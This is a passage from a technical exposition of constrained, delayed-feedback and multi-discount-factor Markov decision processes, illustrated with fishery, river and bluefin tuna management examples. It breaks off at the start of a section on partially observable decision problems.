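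A board with a single fishery might well refuse the lottery, because it has a 55% chance of leaving no birds even though it formally satisfies the constraint.

Randomising every year instead of once doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the river starts healthy, each year of pulsed releases depletes it with probability one half, and the discount factor is 0.9. A single coin flip between steady releases forever and pulsing forever keeps the river healthy for 59% of discounted time on average. A yearly rule that pulses with probability 2/13 when the river is healthy, and always pulses when it is depleted, has exactly the same expected discounted values. A constraint on those values therefore allows both policies or neither, even though the coin flip gives the river an even chance of staying healthy forever and the yearly rule is certain to deplete it permanently, after 13 years on average.

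### A price on the constraint

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to replace the constraint with a price. The *Lagrangian* adds to the main return a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the required level:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_{\text{income}}^{\pi} + \lambda\,(V_{\text{birds}}^{\pi} - 4.5)$$

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.95 | 4.5 | 4.95 |
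| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.1 | 5.05 | 4.5 | 6.05 |

Any policy that meets the floor gets a bonus of zero or more, so the highest score in each row is an upper limit on the income the board can achieve while meeting the floor. The lowest limit is 5.5, at $\lambda = 1$, where A and C tie, and it equals the expected income of the lottery.

The multiplier is the income lost per unit increase in the floor. If the board raised the floor from 4.5 to 5.5, the best lottery would earn 4.5 instead of 5.5, so one more unit of birds costs one unit of income. In this example, the multiplier is the same for any floor between 0 and 10. In general, it stays the same or rises as the floor gets stricter, and it is zero when the floor makes no difference.

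The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest upper limit and the best return that a permitted policy achieves. If the board refuses to randomise, its best income is 4.5 and the gap is 1. With lotteries, the gap is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for constrained MDPs in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every required level.

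Their proof describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state taking each action:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The value of a policy on any objective is then a weighted sum of these shares, divided by $1-\gamma$. For any two policies and any point between their shares, there is a third policy whose shares lie at that point. The yearly rule for the river is an example. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the required levels, and a standard theorem then shows that the gap is zero.

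Paternain and colleagues point out that constraints and weights therefore produce the same Pareto front. The Lagrangian is a weighted sum, so optimizing it can't yield B either. A board that wants B because it dislikes lotteries has to search directly among fixed policies.

Adding a fixed credit for each completed trip fixes the failure of Q-learning in Space Traders. If the credit is worth 90 units of time, then on planet B the indirect route is worth 80, teleporting 76.5 and the direct route 73.1. The agent correctly chooses the indirect route without knowing how many outbound trips failed. On planet A, teleporting and the indirect route tie at 68, and the agent still has to find the right mixture of the two.

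The theorem assumes that the transition function is fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the planner knows only a range of transition probabilities and judges each policy by the worst case in that range. The duality gap is then positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst case can differ between policies, so the value of a mixture of policies is no longer the average of their values. This affects adaptive managers who want a guarantee under every candidate model. Those who average over the models according to their beliefs can still mix policies as before.

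### Learning the price

Nobody knows the right price in advance. Primal-dual methods learn it together with the policy:

1. Start with some price, often zero.
2. Add the price times the constraint reward to the main reward, and improve the policy for this combined reward.
3. Estimate how the policy performs on the constrained objective.
4. Raise the price if the policy falls short of the required level, and lower it if the policy exceeds the level, but never below zero.
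5. Repeat from step 2.

With a step size $\beta$, the fourth step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda - \beta\,(V_c^{\pi} - b)\}$$

Suppose the learner in the fishery example always finds the best policy for the current price, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Round | Price on birds | Best policy | Birds relative to floor | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | −4.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | A | −4.5 | 0.90 |
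| 3 | 0.90 | A | −4.5 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.35 | C | +5.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | A | −4.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | C | +5.5 | 0.70 |

The Lagrange multiplier keeps crossing 1, and the policy keeps switching between fishing without limit and closing the fishery. Over many rounds the learner picks A 55% of the time, because the multiplier's rises and falls balance only at that rate. The average over all rounds is therefore the optimal lottery, although the policy in any one round is far from it. Practical algorithms adjust the policy gradually, but they can oscillate too.

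For this reason, most guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy, and that the one drawn may violate the constraints badly. Engineers normally keep the last policy, which these guarantees don't cover.

Their remedy includes a small bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation. Near a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the best policy then shifts smoothly from A to C instead of jumping, so the multiplier can settle where the mixture is close to the optimal one. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges even with several constraints, and without the common assumption that the process might start in any state. Dropping that assumption is useful because a manager usually cares about the river in its present condition. Halving the permitted error takes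 about 11 times as much computation under their bound, and about 1,000 times as much under a bound that Müller and colleagues proved in 2024, also without this assumption. Both figures are worst cases, and the new algorithm still produces a randomised policy.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the oscillation instead. It includes the multiplier in the state, so the policy keeps responding to it after training. In a fishery, such a policy would allow heavy fishing while the birds were ahead of their target and stop it once they fell behind. This works only if the colony recovers quickly enough in the years without fishing.

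### Fixed penalties

Many engineers skip the price updates and set a penalty weight by hand. In the fishery, this leads only to A or C. Paternain and colleagues think tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

By contrast, if the penalty applies only to a shortfall, with no credit for a surplus, B is the best of the three fixed policies once the penalty exceeds about 1.22 per missing unit of birds. But this penalty is nonlinear, so the ordinary Bellman equation no longer applies.

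Constraints and fixed weights also lead to different choices when conditions change. If the price of fish doubles, A earns 20 instead of 10. A board with a fixed weight of 1 on birds would now choose A and lose all the birds. A board with a floor would keep the same expected number of birds, and the implied price of a bird would double. Which is better depends on whether the board is more certain of how many birds to keep or of what a bird is worth.

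Filippini (2026), in *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, tried to automate the choice of weight in a simulation of a small computing server. The server had to run enough copies of a program to keep the probability of rejecting a request below 5%, but each copy cost money. One agent learned how many copies to run under a given weight on rejections. After every 15,000 training steps, a second agent received the average cost and rejection rate and picked a new weight. The weight settled between 0.8 and 0.9, and the rejection rate approached the 5% limit.

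The experiment covered one program with a regular daily load, and Filippini left a comparison with primal-dual methods to future work. The original problem limited the rejection probability for each program, but the second agent checked only the average over a period, which Filippini acknowledges is less strict.

### Averages, every state and probabilities

The wording of a limit can matter as much as its level. Suppose each harvest policy produces its bird abundance with certainty, and the board considers three ways of writing the same floor:

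| Limit on birds | Best permitted choice | Expected income | Expected birds | Chance of no birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4.5 on average | A 55%, C 45% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 55% |
| Never below 4.5 | B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| At most a 15% chance of falling below 4.5 | A 15%, B 85% | 5.325 | 3.825 | 15% |

A limit on the average lets good outcomes offset bad ones. If the average is discounted, early success can also offset late failure. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a shortage 30 years from now counts about a fifth as much as one today.

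A limit that applies in every state prevents this. When a safe policy exists, the best one is also simple to compute. The analyst removes every action that could lead to a forbidden state, or to a state from which the system can't avoid one, and then solves an ordinary MDP, with no need for a lottery. But a drought or a failed spawning season can push a real population below the floor whatever the manager does, so there may be no policy that satisfies the limit.

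A limit on the probability of a bad event allows for bad luck but does not account for how bad the event is. The last row of the table permits a 15% chance of losing every bird, and its average is lower than the first limit would allow. An analyst can include this kind of limit in a constrained MDP by assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 the first time the population falls below the floor. The state must then record whether this has already happened.

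The constraint also has to make clear what period it covers. A 1% chance of collapse each year, independent of other years, gives a 26% chance of collapse over 30 years.

### A probability floor for bluefin tuna

Atlantic bluefin tuna provide a working example with several kinds of limit at once. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets quotas for the governments whose fleets catch them. ICCAT (2022) adopted a management procedure, a formula that turns monitoring data into quotas every three years, with these objectives:

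| Objective | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Status | At least a 60% probability that each stock is neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, judged mainly in year 30 |
| Safety | At most a 15% probability that either stock falls below a danger level at any point in years 11 to 30 |
| Stability | Quotas rise by no more than 20% and fall by no more than 35% from one period to the next |
| Yield | The highest overall catch |

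Three requirements act as constraints, and catch is the quantity to maximise. Scientists designed several formulas for setting quotas, tested them in simulation and adjusted them to reach the required probabilities, rather than solving a constrained MDP. The tests used 48 models of the two stocks with 48 simulated futures each, 2,304 in all. The chosen formula sets each quota roughly in proportion to an average of five abundance indices, and allows a smaller share to be caught when fish are scarce.

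The scientists tuned the formula to give a stock a 60% chance of meeting the status objective in year 30, which leaves a 40% chance of missing it. The 60% figure combines many models, so it could mean a 60% chance under each model, or near-certain success under some and failure under the rest.

The safety limit leaves out the first ten years because some models start with depleted stocks, which need time to recover. A collapse in year five that was over by year 11 wouldn't count. The stability limit is the only one that ICCAT can guarantee, because ICCAT controls quotas directly, but this limit can work against the others. If abundance halved, the quota would need at least two periods, or six years, to halve too.

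### Choosing the level

Setting a minimum population appears to spare managers from putting a price on birds or tuna. It does make discussion easier, because people can say what population they want to keep and check later whether they kept it. Sometimes the minimum can be set largely from biology or engineering, such as the size below which a population is unlikely to recover.

But any floor that reduces income implies a price for birds, and changing the floor may change that price. A floor also ranks outcomes in a way that few people would. With the floor at 4.5, income of 5.5 and 4.5 birds ranks above income of 5.4 and 9 birds, while income of 100 and 4.4 birds isn't allowed. The same problem can arise with any hard cut-off, such as the proposed zero-harvest threshold for female horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay. If the analyst reports the multiplier, the board can see how much income the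 last protected bird costs and change the floor if that seems wrong.

A board can also set floors that no policy can meet. For example, no mixture of A, B and C gives 6 of both income and birds. Given these floors, a primal-dual learner would keep raising its Lagrange multipliers without settling on a compromise, whereas the reference point method would return the policy with the smallest shortfall.

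ICCAT's documents treat the bluefin levels as decisions for governments. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE*, a guide for the delegates, lists the status objective as one of their four choices. A technical report by ICCAT (2022) shows that the scientists expected the delegates to set the probability for the danger level too. The commission agreed to use 40% of the spawning stock that supports the largest sustainable catch as the danger level.

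Peterson, Walter and Butterworth (2022), in *Results, Features, and Interpretations of the Four Remaining BFT MSE Candidate Management*, compared the last four formulas at status probabilities of 60% and 70% and found that their ranking hardly changed. Scientists could therefore help to choose a formula without deciding how much risk to accept. Requiring a higher probability can only lower the highest catch available.

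Other fisheries use different thresholds. For tropical tunas, ICCAT's *multiTT MSE* gives a status floor of 50%. CCSBT, which regulates southern bluefin, aims for a 50% probability that the stock exceeds 30% of its original reproductive output by 2035. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the criteria differ, but there is no biological reason to choose 60% in particular.

The models matter as much as the level. In 2025 the formula produced a western quota of 2,568 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028, down from 2,726. By then scientists had a new estimate of the western population, based on DNA from about 9,000 adults and 4,000 larvae. They found 56 parent-offspring pairs, and fewer pairs imply a larger population. According to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, the scientists' advice for that year, adding this estimate to the models made the western stock look healthier.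 Retuning the formula to the same objectives raised the western quota to 2,963 tonnes and lowered the eastern one from 48,403 to 45,191.

The procedure allows departures only in exceptional circumstances, and the scientists could not agree on whether the new estimate qualified. ICCAT (2025) then set the western quota at 3,081.6 tonnes, exactly 120% of the original formula's figure and more than either version allowed. It cited a clause under which catches of up to 120% of the formula's quota don't count as exceptional. For the east, it kept the higher, original figure. In a press release, ICCAT (2025) described both quotas as based on the current management procedure.

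The blog post *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025) quotes the conservation group WWF complaining of "political pressure overriding" science-based management. The post argues that the increase is probably too small to harm the fish much, and that the greater damage is to the process. That seems fair. If the DNA estimate is right, the stock can support most of the increase. But the 60% probability came from simulations of the formula as tested, and it may not hold when delegates raise the formula's output by a fifth.

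The western quota for 2029 to 2031 is supposed to follow the procedure strictly, after a review due by 2028. Before ICCAT's meeting in November 2026, Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026) reported that the bluefin quotas would not change that year.

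## Theory of delayed consequences and of stakeholders who discount the future differently

ICCAT sets new bluefin tuna quotas every three years, but it judges the formula behind them mainly by the state of the stocks in year 30. Most managers of wild populations face a similar delay between a decision and its result. Chapman and colleagues list delayed feedback among the main difficulties in three US programmes, which manage duck hunting, the dam on the Tallapoosa River, and the harvest of horseshoe crabs, whose eggs feed migrating shorebirds.

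Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, distinguish three kinds of delay. An action delay means that a decision takes effect late, as when a quota agreed this year applies three years from now. An observation delay means that the manager learns the state late, perhaps because counting and analysis take two years. A cost delay means that a cost or benefit comes late, as when protecting spawners this year increases the catch four years later. They show that an analyst can turn a Markov decision process with constant or random delays into an ordinary one that differs only in the number of states.

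### Decisions still in progress

Suppose quotas take effect after three years. Today's stock is then not enough to predict the future, because the last three quotas have yet to do their work. The remedy, *state augmentation*, is to include them in the state:

$$x_t = (s_t,\ a_{t-3},\ a_{t-2},\ a_{t-1})$$

If instead the stock estimate arrives three years late, the analyst replaces $s_t$ with $s_{t-3}$. In both cases the manager starts from a known stock and works forward through the quotas set since then. The Markov property holds again, so the Bellman equation and Q-learning work as before.

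The growth in the number of states is a much larger problem. With 10 stock levels and 5 possible quotas, a three-year delay gives $10 \times 5^3 = 1{,}250$ states, and a ten-year delay gives about 98 million.

Many of these states are redundant. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge histories that lead to the same belief about the present. For example, a high quota followed by a low one may leave the same stock as a low quota followed by a high one, so the manager has no reason to distinguish them. Lee, Kim and Han prove that in a fully predictable system the merged states never outnumber the original ones, so the fishery again has at most 10 states. In that case, their bound on the data Q-learning needs no longer grows with the delay.

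Fish stocks aren't fully predictable, and two histories seldom give exactly the same transition probabilities. Lee and colleagues therefore also merge histories with nearly the same probabilities and bound the resulting loss. The bound is loose when future rewards are weighted heavily. At a discount factor of 0.95, a mismatch of 0.01 in the probabilities could reduce the return by up to 19% of the gap between the best and worst conceivable returns. The method did better than strong alternatives in experiments with simulated robots, especially when delays were long, but these robots are far more predictable than fish populations.

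*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) surveys another approach, training a neural network to summarise the history in a few numbers.

Delays of varying length can also make results arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) makes its agent use observations strictly in sequence. If the count for year 3 arrives before the count for year 2, the agent sets it aside and keeps planning from year 1. A fishery manager would do better to use the year 3 count at once. The older counts would improve the forecast only if the year 3 count were inaccurate. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) notes that the few earlier learning methods for random delays assumed a fully visible state and observations that arrive in order. Wildlife surveys often meet neither assumption.

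How much does delay slow learning down? *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives a worst-case answer for a learner that faces $K$ episodes in which the rewards may change arbitrarily, and that receives the results of each episode only after some later ones have begun. *Regret* is the total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

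$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the sum of all the delays. The delay adds a separate term, which doesn't grow with the number of states. If every result comes $d$ episodes late, then $D = dK$, and the delay's contribution per episode is proportional to $\sqrt{d/K}$. It shrinks to almost nothing over a million simulated episodes. Over 30 years of real management with a ten-year delay, $\sqrt{d/K}$ is still 0.58.

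### Which action caused a late result

A decision model needs no extra memory to handle a delayed payoff if the analyst knows when the payoff will come and which action caused it. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's results rest on the idea that the analyst can count a payoff at a different step from the one that caused it, as long as it is discounted properly. For example, the analyst can credit this year's protection of spawners with the discounted value of the extra catch in four years.

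An agent usually has to work out which of its actions produced a reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose that restoring a gravel bed adds 2 units to the fish score in year 20 and does nothing else, while each year's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5. The benefit is worth 0.72 today, but the discounted sum of the random variation has a standard deviation of 16. An agent that compares total returns would need about 4,000 simulated runs with the restoration and 4,000 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If it knew to compare only the year-20 scores, it would need about 50 of each.

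*Temporal-difference learning*, which includes Q-learning, reduces the noise by updating each estimate after a single step instead of waiting for the total reward. Chance events in later years then affect the update only through the next state's estimate, where much of their effect averages out.

The drawback is that information about a late payoff travels back only one step per run. Suppose the payoff comes at the end of 20 steps, estimates start at zero, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The first run changes only the estimate for the last step. The estimate for the restoration first changes in run 20 and takes about 200 runs to reach half its correct value. *Eligibility traces* speed this up by updating the recent steps together, but they bring back some of the noise.

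The state also has to include evidence of past actions whose effects are delayed. If it contains only the fish count, a river with a restored bed looks the same as one without for 19 years, and one-step updates can't connect the restoration to its eventual benefit.

### Rewards for early progress

Rewarding progress along the way is the obvious remedy for delayed feedback, but it can change what the agent learns to do. In the earlier river example, pulsed releases can deplete the river and steady releases can restore it. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady releases are best and a healthy river has a value of 80.

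If an engineer adds a bonus of 10 each time a depleted river recovers, the best policy is to pulse until the river is depleted, restore it, collect the bonus and start again. Starting from a healthy river, this policy is worth 91 with the bonuses included, but only 68.5 by the original scores.

*Potential-based reward shaping* avoids this. The engineer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

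$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

| What happens to the river | Simple bonus | Shaping with potential 10 if healthy, 0 if depleted |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | +10 | +9 |
| Stays healthy | 0 | −1 |
| Becomes depleted | 0 | −10 |
| Stays depleted | 0 | 0 |

The discounted shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, because every potential except the first cancels. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy starting from a healthy river by exactly 10, so steady releases, now worth 70, are still better than the cycle, now worth 58.5. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes the optimal policy, and that no other form guarantees this for every transition function and reward. The potentials must be bounded, and in a task that ends, the final state's potential must be zero.

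The discount factor in the formula has to match the one in the return. If the engineer leaves it out, the agent in the river example in effect receives a bonus of 1 for every healthy year. The theorem also concerns only which policy is best in the end. Good potentials speed up learning a great deal, while bad ones can slow it so much that the agent never finds that policy in the available time.

In return redistribution, a program calculates the early rewards. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to predict a run's total reward from what has happened so far, then gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward. If the predicted total rises from 50 to 57 when the agent restores the gravel bed, the agent immediately receives a reward of 7. The redistributed rewards add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same in a task without discounting.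 With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, however, moving a payoff from year 20 to the present without adjusting it would nearly triple its weight.

The method depends on the predictor. If the training data come from managers who restored gravel mainly on rivers that were already recovering, the network may credit the gravel with the recovery. The network also needs more complete runs than a real river can supply, though a simulator can generate them.

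Field programmes more often use a *surrogate*, an early indicator that stands in for the late result, such as counting young salmon instead of returning adults. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for surrogates in 1989, which requires that knowing the treatment must not help predict the final outcome once the surrogate is known.

Hatcheries show how the condition can fail. Suppose 2% of young wild salmon return as adults, and a hatchery doubles the number of young from 100,000 to 200,000. The indicator predicts 4,000 returning adults instead of 2,000, but if only 0.5% of the hatchery fish return, the true number is 2,500. The outcome can also get worse while the indicator improves. Doctors had taken the suppression of irregular heartbeats after a heart attack as a sign of lower risk, but in a large US trial around 1990, more patients died on two drugs that suppressed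 these heartbeats than on a placebo.

Using such an indicator as a potential is safer. The adult count then still determines which policy is best, and a misleading count of young fish only slows learning. But this protection works only if training continues until the adult counts come in, and managers usually turn to surrogates because they can't wait that long.

### How much a late benefit counts

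Even with perfect knowledge of cause and effect, somebody has to decide how much a distant benefit matters.

| Discount factor | Weight of a benefit in 10 years | Weight in 20 years | Benefit in year 20 that justifies a cost of 10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 28 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 12% | 82 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 0.08% | about 12,500 |

The relative gap between the weights that two discount factors give a benefit grows with the delay. One simulated forest-planning task runs for 50 years. A benefit at the end of that period keeps 7.7% of its weight with an annual discount factor of 0.95 and 0.5% with a factor of 0.90.

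Engineers sometimes choose a lower discount factor because it can make learning more stable. In the gravel example, lowering the factor from 0.95 to 0.8 roughly halves the noise in the return, but it also makes the discounted benefit 31 times smaller. The agent would probably learn to ignore the restoration, even though nobody had decided that salmon in year 20 don't matter.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the discount factor is part of the user's utility function, since the MDP does not determine it. The paper proposes learning policies for several discount factors at once and letting the user choose one, as they would from a set of policies that trade off objectives differently. This works well for one user, but if the members of a group discount differently, there may be no single discount factor that suits them all.

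### A group that changes its mind

Two people fish the same stock and care only about the catch. One has loans to repay and uses an annual discount factor of 0.7, while the other hopes to pass the boat on to a child and uses 0.95. They agree to rank plans by the average of their two discounted values. They can take 10 units in year 10, or leave the fish to grow and take 12 in year 11.

| When they decide | Option | Fisher with loans | Fisher with an heir | Average |
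|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 in year 10 | 0.28 | 5.99 | 3.13 |
| Today | 12 in year 11 | 0.24 | 6.83 | 3.53 |
| Year 10 | 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 10 | 12 next year | 8.4 | 11.4 | 9.9 |

Today the two fishers plan to wait for the later catch, but when year 10 comes, they take the 10. Neither has changed their mind, because the fisher with loans always preferred the earlier catch and the other always preferred the later one. Ten years ahead, both catches are worth almost nothing to the fisher with loans, so the joint plan follows the other fisher's preference. By year 10, the catches are close enough that both fishers' preferences affect the choice.

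Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The pair weights next year at 0.825 of this year, but year 11 at 0.94 of year 10, and this ratio approaches 0.95 in later years. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors has this *present bias*, provided they value each year's consumption in the same way. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on year $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often attribute to individual impatience.

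A natural alternative is for the fishers to average their discount factors and always use 0.825. Their plans would then be consistent, but they could end up with a plan that both of them think is worse:

| Catch in years 0, 1 and 2 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.95 | Value at 0.825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 219.0 | 285.25 | 250.6 |
| 127, 34, 140 | 219.4 | 285.65 | 250.3 |

Both fishers prefer the uneven catches, one for the extra fish in year 0 and the other for the extra fish in year 2. But the even catches score higher under the average of their discount factors.

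Jackson and Yariv use an example of this kind to explain their main theorem. The theorem assumes that everyone shares one stream of consumption and that each person has a constant discount factor. The group's utility function must be smooth and respect unanimity, meaning that it ranks one stream above another whenever all the members do. It must also be time-consistent in their sense, meaning that adding the same year to the start of two streams never changes their order. If all the members have different discount factors, the group's ranking must then match that of a single member. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), reaches the same conclusion if the members' discount factors differ at all.

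Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. With a baseline catch of 10, their three plans have these values:

| Plan | Voter at 0 | Voter at 0.5 | Voter at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers the second plan to the first, another majority prefers the third to the second, and another prefers the first to the third. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. The middle voter's favourite, the even catch, loses to the second plan, so the middle voter does not decide the result.

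### One agent with two objectives

The same conflict can arise within a single reinforcement learning agent. A weighted sum of objectives reduces to an ordinary MDP only if every objective has the same discount factor, because otherwise the relative weights change from year to year. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives each objective its own discount factor and notes that most of the literature assumes equal discount factors.

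Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can go. An agent can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
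| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Similarly, a river council that plans every year to begin habitat restoration the next year could end up never beginning it.

Pitis proves that when objectives may discount the future differently, no method of combining them into a ranking that ignores history can meet all of the following conditions. Each objective and the combined ranking must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking. The combined ranking must also meet Harsanyi's indifference condition, which makes the combined value a weighted sum of the objectives'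 values. The method must work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence.

In the central step of the proof, suppose two policies differ only after the next step. Discounting each objective first and then combining them gives objective $i$ a weight of $w_i\gamma_i$. Combining them first and then discounting gives it a weight of $w_i\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the combined discount factor. The weights agree for all objectives only if every $\gamma_i$ equals $\gamma$.

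In Pitis's solution, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. Once the agent has played, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, against 2.68 for playing once more first, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reward for the same action now depends on what came before, so it is non-Markovian in the original states. Adding one number per objective to the state makes it Markovian again and takes far less memory than storing the whole history.

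For the two fishers, the rule shifts the weights from 50% each to 4.5% and 95.5% by year 10. Waiting is then worth 11.26, which is more than 10, so they carry out their plan.

### Whether a group should keep its original plan

The economists Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, had already proposed the same formula in a reply to Jackson and Yariv. The weight of person $i$ in year $\tau$ is

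$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\gamma_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\gamma_j^{\tau}}$$

They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines separate properties:

- *Time consistency* proper means that a plan that is best today is still best when the later years arrive.
- *Time invariance* means that the group ranks possible futures by the same rule at every date.
- *Stationarity* means that, at any one date, postponing two options equally doesn't change their order.

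Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group whose members discount differently can't be stationary unless it follows one person, so it must give up either consistency or invariance. A group that changes its members' weights over time gives up invariance. Alcalá (2016) likewise finds in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* that collective preferences can be time-consistent without being stationary. This seems right, and it means that the "necessity" of time inconsistency in Jackson and Yariv's subtitle holds only for groups that keep the same weights forever.

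In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked people to act as planners and choose payments for others. Coloured tokens represented periods, and each recipient's exchange rates for the colours represented a discount factor. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the study's definition. But Millner and Heal point out that the planners made one-off choices and never had to carry out or revise a plan. The experiment therefore provides good evidence against stationarity but little evidence about whether planners would break their own plans.

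Whether consistency is desirable depends on who the group is. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. By 70, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would divide what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada, which most people would find unfair. Their other example is a country with an oil field that will last for generations. Each generation uses its own weights to decide how much to extract, and there is little reason to expect it to follow an earlier generation's weights.

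A fishery has features of both examples. Some of the same families may fish there for decades, but the council's members change. The twins' solution of splitting the asset isn't available. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a village that can divide a meadow into private plots but can't divide its fishing ground, because fish move, so the villagers have to agree on one harvest rate.

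Keeping the original plan also disadvantages impatient stakeholders. Under the changing weights, the fisher with loans has 4.5% of the influence after ten years and 0.2% after twenty. Pakhnin notes that the most patient member eventually dominates any such weighted sum. The fisher with loans might accept this at the start in return for larger early catches, but a successor with new loans probably wouldn't.

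According to *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), some economists avoid the impossibility by weakening the unanimity condition. The two fishers could then use 0.825 forever and accept that they will sometimes reject a plan both prefer. Pakhnin also describes a "sophisticated" planner who foresees future reversals and picks the best plan that later decisions will actually follow. For the fishers, this means not counting on the 12 units in year 11 unless something commits them to waiting. A management procedure like ICCAT's can be such a commitment, though a fairly loose one, as the 2025 western bluefin quota showed.

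Pitis is wary of strict consistency too, because it applies the first decision maker's preferences forever. One alternative is to reset the weights every $N$ steps, but in the work-and-play example the agent would then play once every $N$ steps. Pitis prefers "historical discounting", in which the influence of past weights fades gradually.

In a test of this idea, the agent's tastes shift over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. With no memory of past weights, it plays for five steps and then once every ten steps, which is worth 2.64 to the first decision maker. With a memory factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten steps, which is worth 3.11. Full commitment is worth 3.20, so the first decision maker gives up only about 3% of that value for a policy that eventually adapts to the new tastes. This is one small example, and a real council would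 still have to choose how quickly its founders' priorities should fade.

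## Theory of noisy observations and learning while managing

A fishery manager may have to wait three years for a fish count, but managers of some other programmes never learn the true number of animals. Sumatran tigers, for example, are so rare and secretive that rangers can work in a forest for years without seeing one and still not know whether any are left.

Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, use the tigers as their main example. The local population is either extant or extinct. Each year, park managers protect the tigers, survey for them with camera traps, or do nothing:

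| Action | Cost | Chance that tigers die out | Chance of detecting tigers if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 18.8 | 5.8% | 1% |
| Survey | 10.8 | 10% | 78% |
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 1% |

A living tiger population brings in 175 a year, extinction is permanent, and there are no false sightings. If managers could see the true state, they would protect the tigers as long as there were any and then stop. A POMDP describes the harder problem in which they can't see the true state. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function $Z(a,s',o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

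### Why a belief can serve as the state

A manager needs more than the latest observation to choose an action. "No tigers seen" means much more after two years of surveys than after a year of protection. The full history would be enough, but with three possible actions and two possible observations each year, there are about 60 million possible histories over ten years.

The belief $b(s)$, the probability of each state, summarises the history. Managers update it with Bayes' rule:

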